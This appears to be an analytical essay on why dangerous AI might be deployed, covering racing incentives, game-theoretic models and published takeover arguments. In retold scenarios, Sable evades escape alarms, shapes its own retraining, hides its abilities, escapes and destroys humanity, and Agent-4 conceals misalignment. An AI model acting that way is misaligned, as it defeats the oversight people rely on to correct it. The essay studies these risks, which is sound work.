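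Garfinkel was optimistic mostly about building safe machines, whereas the superforecasters were optimistic about what would happen if that proved hard. Some of their optimism may be about deployment. Seven of the 21 put the chance of high-impact failures below 10 percent, and four of those seven had put the chance that alignment would be difficult at 50 percent or more. One was certain that alignment would be difficult but gave high-impact failures a chance of one in 100,000. A forecaster could give such a low estimate either because they agree with Pinker that nobody would release a dangerous machine, or because they expect people to release one but stop it before it does much damage.

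The group also answered a direct question with no intermediate steps. Assuming artificial general intelligence existed by 2070, the group gave a 6 percent chance that loss of control would destroy humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. That is higher than its 1 percent for the six premises, but the direct question covered 130 more years and did not require the disaster to follow Carlsmith's route, so the gap cannot be attributed to the staged format alone.

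Carlsmith had not changed his estimate much in response. He said that the superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much, that their record was less proven on long-range questions, and that he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

### Thorstad's restatement

In his June 2026 critique, Thorstad uses the condensed wording of Carlsmith's premises. He labels them Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe, and has no label for deployment. Power-Seeking is the premise that some misaligned systems "will seek power over humans in high-impact ways".

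A reader may think that such systems would seek power if anyone used them, but that nobody will. That reader has to reject the premise called Power-Seeking, which makes a belief about human caution look like a belief about the machines' motives. Thorstad lists ways to resist the argument, including doubting that the technology is feasible, asking what disempowerment would involve, and denying that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. He does not mention that people might decline to use the machines, although this was the most familiar objection in the public debate of 2018 and 2019.

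The omission barely weakens Thorstad's own case. He argues that power may be useful to a machine without the machine pursuing it so far as to disempower humanity, just as money would be useful to him but he would not rob a bank to get it. If he is right, people could deploy the machines without causing this catastrophe, so his case hardly depends on why they would deploy them.

It is a bigger problem for a defender of the argument who relies on the same list. Thorstad asks for evidence that machines will care far too little about human disempowerment, or will value some other goal enough to outweigh that concern. If a defender found that evidence, developers could read it too, and a machine known to have such values would be much harder to sell than one with a slight preference for green tea. Stronger evidence of severe misalignment would therefore make the argument depend more on Carlsmith's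 account of why people would deploy such machines anyway.

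## Statements since 2022 that make racing an assumption

By 2022, writers on AI risk expected readers to ask why anyone would use a dangerous AI system, and several answered early in their arguments. The most common answer was that developers are racing each other. Some writers argued for this, while others assumed it and moved on to the technical problem that interested them more.

### The client and the developer

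Katja Grace's page on incentives, written for AI Impacts in August 2022, is the fullest defence of the deployment step from this period, and it hardly relies on a race. In its opening example, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. They believe that the AI has bad motives and goals of its own, and that humanity is gradually losing power as resources pass to such systems. They care about this, but one legal case adds very little to the problem, so they will not pay thousands of dollars more to avoid such a small contribution.

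Suppose, using invented figures, that each case given to the AI does $1 million of harm, spread across humanity, and that the client minds a stranger losing a dollar as much as losing half a cent of their own. The client counts the harm as $5,000, which is less than the $9,900 saved, and hires the AI. A million clients who reason this way save about $10 billion in total and do $1 trillion of harm.

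Pinker and LeCun had pictured engineers foolishly putting a machine in charge of everything. In Grace's example, a client gives an AI lawyer one lawsuit, knowing what the system is like and judging their own interests correctly. This explains why customers would not keep such a system off the market. The example's weakness is that it doesn't explain why governments, which already decide who may practise law and could forbid AI lawyers, would allow them to be sold.

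In Grace's other example, a developer sees a 1 percent chance that this model is the dangerous one and deploys it to save a career. That reasoning holds only while the estimate stays low. If the developer values humanity's future at ten careers, and calling off the project would end one, they should stop once the chance passes 10 percent. The developer expects some model to be dangerous eventually but never has good grounds for thinking it is this one. A test that identified the dangerous model would change the developer's decision but not the client's, because the client already knows the model is dangerous.

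Grace gives four reasons to expect such situations to be common if advanced AI really does threaten extinction:

- The catastrophe may come decades after the decisions that led to it.
- People care much less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. They rarely give large amounts of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it.
- Many people say they do not care, for its own sake, whether humanity survives in the long run.
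- A system that roughly shares its owner's short-term goals can serve them well before it harms everyone. A coal company might profit from an AI that mined aggressively, until the AI had enough resources to mine on a destructive scale.

If disaster followed within a few years, the first reason would fail, and the other three would have to outweigh the developer's fear of dying.

Grace treats rivalry only as something that makes matters worse. She does not try to show that people expect others to use dangerous systems anyway, and she doesn't need to, because both the client and the developer would go ahead even if nobody else did.

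### Why customers might refuse

Later that month, Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) listed the gaps she saw in the argument for catastrophe. Her outline of that argument starts by assuming that people build superhuman systems and has no separate step in which they deploy them, although she had just defended such a step. Some of her objections still apply to deployment.

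A machine that always did whatever maximised a single measure of success would often have a reason to seek control of everything. Grace argues that if such machines are as hard to use safely as the catastrophe argument claims, buyers will want less relentless ones, even if they aren't thinking about extinction, because the same trait would also cause smaller unwelcome surprises. She observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who try to advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to settle on machines that pursue goals less relentlessly, but still more relentlessly than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

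Grace also objects that AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees, because nobody understands them well enough to be sure what they value. A slightly misaligned system does its work slightly worse, and even a perfectly aligned one is harder to rely on if its owner cannot check that it is aligned. Grace presents this as another obstacle to AI taking over human work, which a large enough advantage in ability could overcome.

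Her two pages are more consistent than they first appear. Suppose the AI lawyer has a 30 percent chance of quietly working against its own client, at a cost to the client of $20,000. Its expected cost, including the fee, is $6,100, which is still less than the human lawyer's. At 50 percent the expected cost is $10,100, and the client hires the human. Distrust therefore protects people from systems that might harm their users, but it doesn't stop them from using a system that serves them faithfully at everyone else's expense.

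Grace also points out that intelligence brings little power to something that cannot own property, vote or receive wages, and people may choose not to give machines these rights. In one future she describes, suspicion keeps AI systems weak, but they speak so movingly that people are constantly at risk of handing them power out of pity for them as an oppressed minority.

Developers now sell agents that carry out long tasks with less supervision than before, so experience since 2022 has gone against part of Grace's argument. Grace imagined a world in which most customers wanted systems that transformed an input, as image generators did, and few wanted systems that pursued goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that agents remain unreliable on complex tasks, but customers evidently tolerate a good deal of untrustworthiness when the work is useful and they can recover from the mistakes.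 Nobody has yet shown that they would tolerate it in a system that could do irreversible damage.

### Cotra sets the question aside

In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, made racing one of three explicit assumptions. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of work, rewarding it when human judges approve of the result. She concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if all three of the following hold:

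- **Racing forward.** Companies try hard to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.
- **The method scales.** Training larger models in this way on harder tasks eventually produces systems that can advance science by themselves.
- **Naive safety effort.** Companies work hard to make models behave well from day to day, but take only obvious precautions against a takeover.

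Cotra says she makes the first and third assumptions so that she can start by working out what would happen if nobody did anything special to prevent a takeover, not because she believes them. In her experience, conversations about the chance of a takeover tend to turn into conversations about how people would respond to warnings, or whether they would build such powerful systems at all.

This is a respectable way to study a danger, like asking how a fire would spread if the sprinklers failed, but the result is conditional. A reader who thought there was a 20 percent chance that all three assumptions would hold would get a little over a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from Cotra's route. They would have to judge separately the risk in the other 80 percent of cases, where at least one assumption fails.

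Many safety researchers hope that companies will advance until they reach a danger zone and then become more careful. Cotra is substantially less optimistic. She thinks somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, will try to race ahead, and that everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first. She defers her reasons to another occasion. She also thinks the world could coordinate, with a lot of preparation.

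Cotra gives more support for the assumption about safety. Ordinary training may be enough to stop a model from insulting users or deleting a company's code, faults that make it hard to sell. Many researchers and executives did not seem to think a takeover was likely under these conditions. A company could therefore be sincere about safety, fix everything its customers complained about, and still take few precautions against a takeover.

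Cotra's racing assumption is about training, and deployment follows from it. Magma keeps Alex in a laboratory where engineers can easily shut it down, then sends out many copies to do research in the real world. Cotra doesn't really expect such a clean division. She thinks developers will most likely train and improve large models over many years while people use them, with no real line between deploying today's model and training tomorrow's. If she is right, a race to train models is also largely a race to deploy them, and the decision to release a dangerous system may be hard to identify even in hindsight.

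### The careful developer's problem

Later in 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked what a careful developer should do when it is about to build something extremely powerful. He called this the deployment problem. Others had asked why a careless developer would release a dangerous system. Karnofsky compared the problem to a race through a minefield in which one mine could kill all the runners. A developer that hurries may cause the disaster itself, but if it delays, somebody less cautious may cause it instead.

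Karnofsky mostly assumes there will be a race. He expects powerful AI to offer so much money and power that many people will want to deploy it quickly, perhaps even if they think this is bad for the world, but he gives little support for this claim. He focuses on what cautious developers and governments could do. They could make their own systems safer, measure and demonstrate the danger, agree to slow down together, guard their secrets, and watch for reckless projects elsewhere. He thinks they might also use safe AI to defend against dangerous AI, and should then deploy it urgently.

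This last proposal gives conscientious people a reason to deploy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company thinks its system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it waits, it expects a 60 percent chance that a rival will release a system with a 20 percent chance of causing one. Waiting then carries a 12 percent risk, so the company deploys, provided that deploying first would neutralise the rival. But if the true risk from its own system is 15 percent, deploying is more dangerous than waiting. Karnofsky recognises the temptation to think one's own system safer than other people's.

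*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes a company that licenses a much bigger model to military and financial customers, although one employee worries that this could lead to disaster. A colleague answers that the disaster to prevent is a competitor reaching the market first, and shows a chart in which alarming incidents have become very rare. The first employee suggests that the models may only have learned not to get caught. The conversation is believable, but Karnofsky tells the story to help readers picture the danger, and he assumes the incentives to race.

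In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, strongly rejected the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, agreements will be harder to reach than the minefield analogy suggests, because a company that is happy with its speed has no reason to agree to slow down.

*Clarifying AI X-risk*, published in November 2022 by Zachary Kenton, Rohin Shah and six colleagues at what is now Google DeepMind, offers a social explanation other than racing. The group reviewed existing accounts of how misaligned AI might cause a catastrophe, sorted them by technical cause and by the path to disaster, and looked for a version that all its members found plausible. Besides technical causes, their version includes social ones, chiefly that important people fail to understand the problem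 and society responds inadequately to warnings. It does not argue that there will be a race or depend on one, since a company that misunderstands a warning may deploy even if it has no competitors. But the group was describing how a catastrophe would most likely happen if one occurred, so it could include an inadequate response without showing that such a response was probable.

### How the catastrophe cancels out

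The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, December 2025) goes furthest in treating the race as given. Tan argues that when two rivals are deciding whether to deploy, the size of the catastrophe does not affect their decision.

Suppose that an AI has a probability *p* of being safe. If it is safe, whoever deploys it first gains *V* and the other gets nothing. If it is not, both suffer a loss of *D*. Deploying costs *I*. The two possible outcomes for a player are then worth:

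- if it deploys first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- if its rival deploys first: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The expected harm from catastrophe, (1 − *p*)*D*, appears in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first cancels it and leaves *pV* − *I*. Each player therefore wants to go first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*p*, however bad *D* is.

A player with no rival would deploy only if the first line were above zero, which requires *V* to exceed (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region". With the invented values *p* = 0.8 and *I* = 8, and a catastrophe that costs each player 100, a racing player deploys once the prize is above 10, while a player alone would wait until it was above 35. If the prize is 20, the payoffs are:

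| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −12 | −20 | 8 |
| 1,000 | −192 | −200 | 8 |

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on an assumption in the second line, which gives the value of waiting when the rival is certain to deploy a system exactly as dangerous as one's own. Under that assumption, nobody can avoid the risk by waiting, so the risk is not a reason to wait.

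To relax the assumption, let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if the player waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. Waiting is now worth −*q*(1 − *p*)*D*, and the advantage of deploying is *pV* − *I* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*D*. A worse catastrophe now deters the player, unless the player is certain that the rival will deploy. If *D* is 100, the player should deploy only if the rival is more than 60 percent likely to. If *D* is 1,000, the threshold rises to 96 percent.

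Tan openly assumes that a race is already under way and treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. He contrasts his model with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the harm of war still affects its decision. He also discusses work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modelled a choice made before the race begins and found that rivals can cooperate stably when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's result therefore explains why a race would be hard to leave, but it is not evidence that anyone is in one.

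*D* also matters again if we drop the assumption that both systems are equally dangerous. If a player thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, going first is worth an extra *D* multiplied by the difference in the two probabilities. If *D* is 100 and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, that adds 10. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so the people who most fear a catastrophe and most trust themselves have the strongest reason to hurry. The formula describes Karnofsky's careful company. It also implies that a player that thought its rival was safer would have a reason to let the rival win.

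Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not stop the race, because the prize will still go to the winner alone. That holds if a disaster only teaches people that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. But a disaster might also lower their estimate of *p*, which would raise the threshold *I*/*p*. If *p* dropped from 0.8 to 0.4 in the example, the threshold would double from 10 to 20, and the player would no longer gain by going first. An accident can therefore slow the race if it persuades developers that their own machines probably won't work as intended.

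Two remedies follow from the model. A regulator could require a developer to post a large sum in advance, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. This adds a cost that the rival does not share. The sum would have to be twice *D* to make the developer as cautious as society would want, and Tan admits that nobody could post that much against global ruin. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need about 42 percent of it, and at 50 percent there is no reason to go first. A promise to share might be hard to believe from a winner who could dominate the world.

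### Whether the rival is certain to race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), the main published reply to the case for racing, disputes the certainty that Tan assumes. It addresses the view that a country, usually the United States, should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its own interest. It identifies four assumptions behind this view: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and somebody else is racing or probably will.

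The paper begins with a prisoner's dilemma and then revises it. The numbers show what one country gets, and the paper warns that only their order matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

They lower the value of a mutual race because it would increase several dangers at once, including nuclear war, and waste much safety research. Testing whether a model is dangerous achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping work on a dangerous one. They lower the value of racing alone because a decisive lead may be hard to get and keep. Rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre, and if AI improved itself very quickly, its owners might lose control of the system meant to give them the advantage.

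After these revisions, the paper observes, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true in the strict sense, since a country now does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back. But it still does better by racing if its rival races, so on these numbers alone racing is never the worse choice. The paper adds in a note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would change the right-hand column. Its main answer, however, is that a country's choice affects its rival's.

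Suppose the rival is 40 percent likely to race if the country holds back, and 90 percent likely if it races. On the revised numbers, holding back is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, and racing is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.2. If the rival were 90 percent likely to race in either case, holding back would be worth only 0.3, and the country should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is certain to race whatever the country does, so they take no position on how to respond to one. They and Tan therefore do not clearly disagree about that one case.

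The dispute is therefore largely about facts. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that a race between nations had begun. They pointed to modest government spending on the most advanced AI, researchers who still moved between countries, and developers who published their models for anyone to use. In October 2026 Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still judged, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though they described an American administration determined to win. A country can start a race by wrongly believing it is already in one, because each side will then take the other's preparations as proof of a race.

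Competition does not have to make companies careless, though none of this shows that they will be careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from the same month, accepts that rivals acting sensibly in their own interest can produce a less safe result for everyone, but denies that they always do. Liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. Competition also tends to work through particular decisions, such as how long to test a model or when to release it, and one has to show how it affects those decisions in the setting concerned.

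*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* treats wartime pressure to deploy misaligned AI as plausible but highly conditional. That pressure depends on how much speed and capability an army gives up by using a safer system, and on how much commanders value weapons that behave predictably. If the safer system is almost as good, an army has little reason to deploy the misaligned one.

### What developers did in 2026

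In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to create tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter provides some evidence about whether developers want to race and whether they can stop.

The letter is evidence that not everyone inside the companies wants to go as fast as possible. The signatories may also have thought that no company could safely slow down alone, since they appealed to a government for an international solution. But employees do not set release dates, and the letter does not show that their employers would accept a slower pace or that the signatories would refuse to work on the next model if the pace did not slow.

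Dario Amodei, who runs an AI company, called for a slowdown in September. OpenAI head Sam Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. In November Amodei published a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training, though he opposed a general pause.

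When several competitors ask for the same restraint, it is more likely that they would prefer a slower race, and less likely that each is certain to race whatever the others do. This is weak evidence against the assumption in Tan's model and against Karnofsky's view of how developers feel, because a company gives up very little by asking everyone to slow down. It can support a common limit, either sincerely or because the limit would burden its smaller rivals more, and keep racing until the limit exists. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. His reaction suggests that developers' support would not be enough to get the laws passed, whatever their motives.

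Anthropic also acted alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

The pause on releases is the most direct evidence about the deployment step, because a leading company held back products it could have sold. It refutes the strongest version of the racing assumption, that competitive pressure always leads companies to release their models. But the company was responding to a weakness it had found, and the danger was that customers would misuse the models. The pause does not show what the company would do with a model that seemed well behaved but was secretly misaligned, or with one whose faults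 would take years to repair while rivals moved ahead.

The training delay shows that a developer will sometimes spend time on safety without an accident to force it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued in the meantime, and the decision did not bind anyone else. If the forecast is right, the delay gave the world very little extra time. So small an effect also suggests that Anthropic lost little progress, so the delay is poor evidence that it would accept a serious loss of ground. The forecast concerns one delay by one company, so it does not show that slowing down is futile. A limit that applied to all the leading developers, and to their research as well as their largest training runs, could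 have a much larger effect.

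## The reply that building the system is already enough

Most of Carlsmith's reviewers disputed his numbers, and Nate Soares also objected to how he produced them. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 77 percent or more, compared with Carlsmith's 5 percent, and attributed part of the difference to dividing the argument into steps. If he is right, arguing separately for deployment may only make the danger look smaller than it is.

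### Whether dividing the argument lowers the estimate

People who want to be reasonably uncertain tend to give each step of an argument a probability near 50 percent. Whatever the argument is about, six such steps multiply to about 1.6 percent and three to 12.5 percent. Carlsmith had written both a six-step and a three-step version, and his 5 percent falls between those results. Soares calls the error the multi-stage fallacy. In his example, the forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages in 2015 and gave him about a 2 percent chance of getting through them all, but Trump won.

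Carlsmith can multiply his estimates because each is conditional on the earlier ones, but he may still set the later ones too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that a catastrophe takes three failures. Each failure has a 10 percent chance in the competent world and a 90 percent chance in the incompetent one. Averaged over the two worlds, each has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. But the first failure would be strong evidence that the world is incompetent, so the second should get 82 percent and the third 89 percent. The correct total is 36.5 percent, almost three times as high.

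Soares's own estimate fell, as he had feared, from 77 percent with three steps to 69 percent when he quickly estimated all six of Carlsmith's.

Soares also thought Carlsmith had divided the wrong outcome into steps. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe requires many things to go wrong, so humanity survives if any one of them goes right. Soares sketched an argument in which survival requires that humanity has at least twenty years to prepare, that alignment is fairly easy, and that researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which leaves a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares did not endorse the numbers. He wanted to show that the same modesty leads to optimism or pessimism depending on which outcome is divided into steps.

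Carlsmith answered that some arguments do need many things to happen. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thought that when one cause links several steps, a good argument should make that cause a premise. He could not reduce his own argument to fewer than about three claims: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and die. The difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection with how soon AI arrives.

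He found the survival argument helpful but doubted that humanity needs to meet all three of its conditions. If meeting all three guarantees survival, and humanity still has a 20 percent chance of surviving otherwise, its overall chance of survival rises from 22.5 percent to 38 percent.

Soares's charge is strongest for the premises about human behaviour. The same companies and governments decide how much to spend on safety, whether to use a doubtful system, and what to do after an accident. If they have already used a system they had reason to distrust, we should expect less caution from them at the next step. That justifies raising the later estimates, but the steps should stay separate, because a reader can't adjust the probability of deployment in light of earlier steps unless the argument mentions deployment.

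### A badly run world

Soares expected that people would still have decisions to make and would make them badly. He suspected that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith was over the phrase "superficially attractive to deploy", because he thought people might deploy a system that did not even look good.

In one of Soares's examples, a system draws up plans to kill all humans. Its developers retrain it until the plans stop appearing, although critics warn that this will hide the behaviour without removing it. In another, a team knows that its system is unsafe, but some government already has a copy and is using it recklessly, so the team concludes that deploying the system itself is the smaller risk. Soares compared the world to *Catch-22*, a novel in which the war effort is a farce, and cited the response to the coronavirus as evidence.

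Carlsmith found the case of the rival government easy to imagine. He did not believe that the head of a laboratory who saw a literal plan for human extinction would just order more training. He also pointed out that incompetence can lead to too much caution, as it has with nuclear power. He thought it misleading to picture a "big red deploy button" that developers press with almost no idea what will happen. He expected them to release systems in limited settings, see what went wrong and withdraw some of the systems' powers, so the chance of disaster at each stage would depend on what the developers had learned by then.

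The two also disagreed about how people would respond to a serious accident. Soares observed that a pandemic costing around $10 trillion had not led the world to stop gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, even though only a few academics stood to lose, and that AI has far richer defenders. Carlsmith called this example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had provoked strong reactions. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and threats to bomb data centres.

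Soares agreed that a disaster like that might change minds. He did not expect to see one, because he thought few systems would be strong enough to kill 50 million people but too weak to kill everybody. His pessimism therefore rests on two claims. One is that people would deploy dangerous systems even after a warning, which is a stronger form of Carlsmith's view. The other is that capabilities will pass through the middle range too quickly for any warning, which would make human judgement matter much less.

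### The first critical try

Yudkowsky made the second claim the centre of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. He argues that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a system is intelligent enough that a mistake would be fatal. He thinks it makes little difference whether anyone has authorised the system to act. If its owners asked it to build something at the nanoscale, it might build lethal nanomachines instead. It might also get onto the internet without permission and pay a stranger to mix the ingredients for them. Yudkowsky thinks a system much more intelligent than people would need only a conversation, since it could manipulate whoever was reading its answers.

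On these assumptions, a developer cannot safely consult such a system even if it stays in the laboratory. The developer could still refuse to run it, but Yudkowsky argues that restraint by the leaders would only delay the danger unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. If the leading developer could destroy the world today, he writes, five others will be able to in two years. He adds that building something harmless, such as a sponge, would not stop the next laboratory from building a dangerous system.

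He concludes that careful developers would have to use a powerful system themselves, to do something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a deadly one. He calls this a pivotal act. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he says he doesn't advocate it. A system able to do that could also kill everyone, so everyone's survival would depend on its alignment.

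This is an argument for the deployment step, although Yudkowsky doesn't call it one. It relies on the number of developers and on even the most conscientious of them having a reason to go ahead. By 2022 he was describing something close to a world he had thought unlikely in 2008, in which no one could stop the builders.

The weak point is the claim that no safer action would be enough. Yudkowsky says that nobody has found one and that there is no reason one should exist, but he is looking for something a single developer could do with one machine. A treaty limiting everyone's chips would serve the same purpose, and he and Soares now campaign for one.

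### Before and After

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) refers to building the AI but not to releasing it. The book's central distinction is between two periods, Before and After. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. The boundary depends on what the AI is able to do, regardless of what it is permitted to do.

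*A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an online discussion of the book, reproduces the authors' explanation of why tests in the first period tell developers little about the second. Suppose you are considering making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses the position. But the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good conduct proves little about what he would do with an army. Researchers might try to simulate the real opportunity for an AI, or read its thoughts. Either approach would rely on a theory of how its mind works, which they cannot test under the conditions that matter without taking the risk.

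The book illustrates the danger with a story, which SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells. A company called Galvanic finishes training a model called Sable and runs it overnight on difficult mathematics, using 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours. Sable uses most of that capacity to learn and improve its methods of thought. Its reasoning changes so much that alarms designed for earlier models no longer detect a plan to escape. Sable knows that Galvanic will use the night's work to train it further, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving problems, and the training builds them into every later copy. It also decides not to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem, because that would attract attention.

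Galvanic's engineers are pleased, and days later they release Sable to corporate customers. The copies begin to coordinate, steal the file that contains the model, and run it on unmonitored computers. A plague and the end of humanity follow.

The release matters in this story because Sable has its plan before any customer uses it, but the customers' networks let it act. If Galvanic had locked the model away after that night, Sable would have needed another way out. Yudkowsky and Soares present such details as illustrations and the ending as their only prediction. They could invent another route, but the reader would have to trust that one would always exist.

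The story still depends on human decisions before the release. Somebody chose to run a new kind of model overnight, on an enormous number of chips, to see what it could do. If nobody had run it, the model would have remained a file on a disk. The title is accurate only if "building" includes running the finished system, and the fatal decision in this account is to run a test rather than to launch a product. That makes Pinker's objection harder to sustain, because he expected sensible engineers to test a machine, though it may take a fool to put an untested one in charge of the world.

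The Sable scenario repeats several older assumptions. One system outgrows the rest of the world, as in Bostrom's account of a decisive strategic advantage, and hides its abilities until it can win. It also improves very fast. According to passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts as Sable has in its sixteen hours, even if each thought counted for only one word. AI in Context's video version uses a more ordinary model, which thinks in text and retrains itself, because the video's makers believed the danger did not require such breakthroughs.

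Competition matters less to the book's argument. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent, and thus not a threat?*, a page on the book's website, cites Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and Boeing's 737 MAX to show that companies that cut corners can remain industry giants. This helps explain why Galvanic would be in a hurry, but if the book is right about the rest, a company that wasn't in a hurry could end the same way.

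### How much depends on a sudden jump

The strongest published criticism of this account is Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine Asterisk. The book says that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Collier replies that this follows only if AI goes quickly from well below human ability to far above it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, researchers can learn from systems that resemble the dangerous ones and will have more than one attempt. Yet the book discusses a rapid takeoff in only two sentences of its introduction and does not defend the idea.

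Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Collier disagrees, and others have had similar doubts. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, thought that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make the chance of a takeover much more complicated to analyse. According to a review in Lawfare, the book's thesis depends on three open questions, one of which is what happens before the first superhuman AI.

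Yudkowsky is right that a boundary exists however slowly AI approaches it. At some point, a system that could not have taken over is followed by one that could, and nobody can rehearse that change. But the speed affects people's chances of getting through it safely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI improves in ten steps, each with a 5 percent chance that existing safety methods stop working. If people can see and repair any failure in the first nine steps, they face a 5 percent risk at the last. If AI covers all ten steps in one night, the risk is about 40 percent.

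Defenders of the book reply that the most important failure, the treacherous turn, would not show up in the first nine steps. They argue that it does not require a jump as long as the AI can hide its intentions.

One participant in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who works on alignment, thought it very unlikely that AI could hide its intentions perfectly for years, across many generations of models, while still making mistakes at everything else. The participant saw no single "Game Day", because companies are constantly giving models longer tasks and more independence. The participant expected to see increasingly large failures, and thought that if humanity lost, it would have "had many shots and missed them all".

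Missing many warning shots seems more likely if progress is gradual, but the argument then needs the deployment step again, because people would have to see systems fail and keep giving power to the next ones. The participant admitted that people might explain the failures away. *Will there be warning shots?*, another page on the book's website, answers "Maybe" and argues that people must prepare in order to benefit from them. NASA could find out what had gone wrong after the fatal Apollo 1 fire because its engineers understood their spacecraft well. Building the system is enough by itself only if there is a jump in progress or perfect concealment, and otherwise one still has to explain why people would carry on.

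### Models that go to work before release

Even without a jump, there is another reason to doubt that deployment is a separate step. Developers now use their models inside the company, sometimes long before releasing them to customers.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, argues that AI companies will first use their most advanced systems internally. It found almost no governance of such use, which California's SB 53 has since begun to address. The report warns that a misaligned model helping with AI research might influence the systems that follow it, and that a company might use its own models to become enormously powerful without outsiders knowing.

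The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, shows how the first danger could develop. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each model to help build the next. Agent-1 makes the company's research on algorithms 50 percent faster. Agent-2 triples the speed, and OpenBrain decides not to release it, officially for safety but mainly to use it for the company's own research. OpenBrain then runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which write code better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, hides this, and prepares to shape Agent-5 to suit itself.

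All of this can happen without a public release of Agent-4. In the scenario, OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external release, so the institute doesn't see models used only inside the company.

The company's caution towards the public therefore requires little sacrifice and protects nobody from the greatest danger. This also matters for judging real companies, since Anthropic's pause on general releases would not prevent a misaligned model from influencing its successor.

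In *AI 2027*, unlike in the story of Sable, the AI systems improve over months, several companies and countries compete, and the staff have chances to notice what is wrong. OpenBrain's employees repeatedly give their models more to do. Each decision is easy to defend, because the last model was useful and a Chinese rival is close behind. Carlsmith gives the same reasons for expecting deployment, but here they apply to decisions inside the company.

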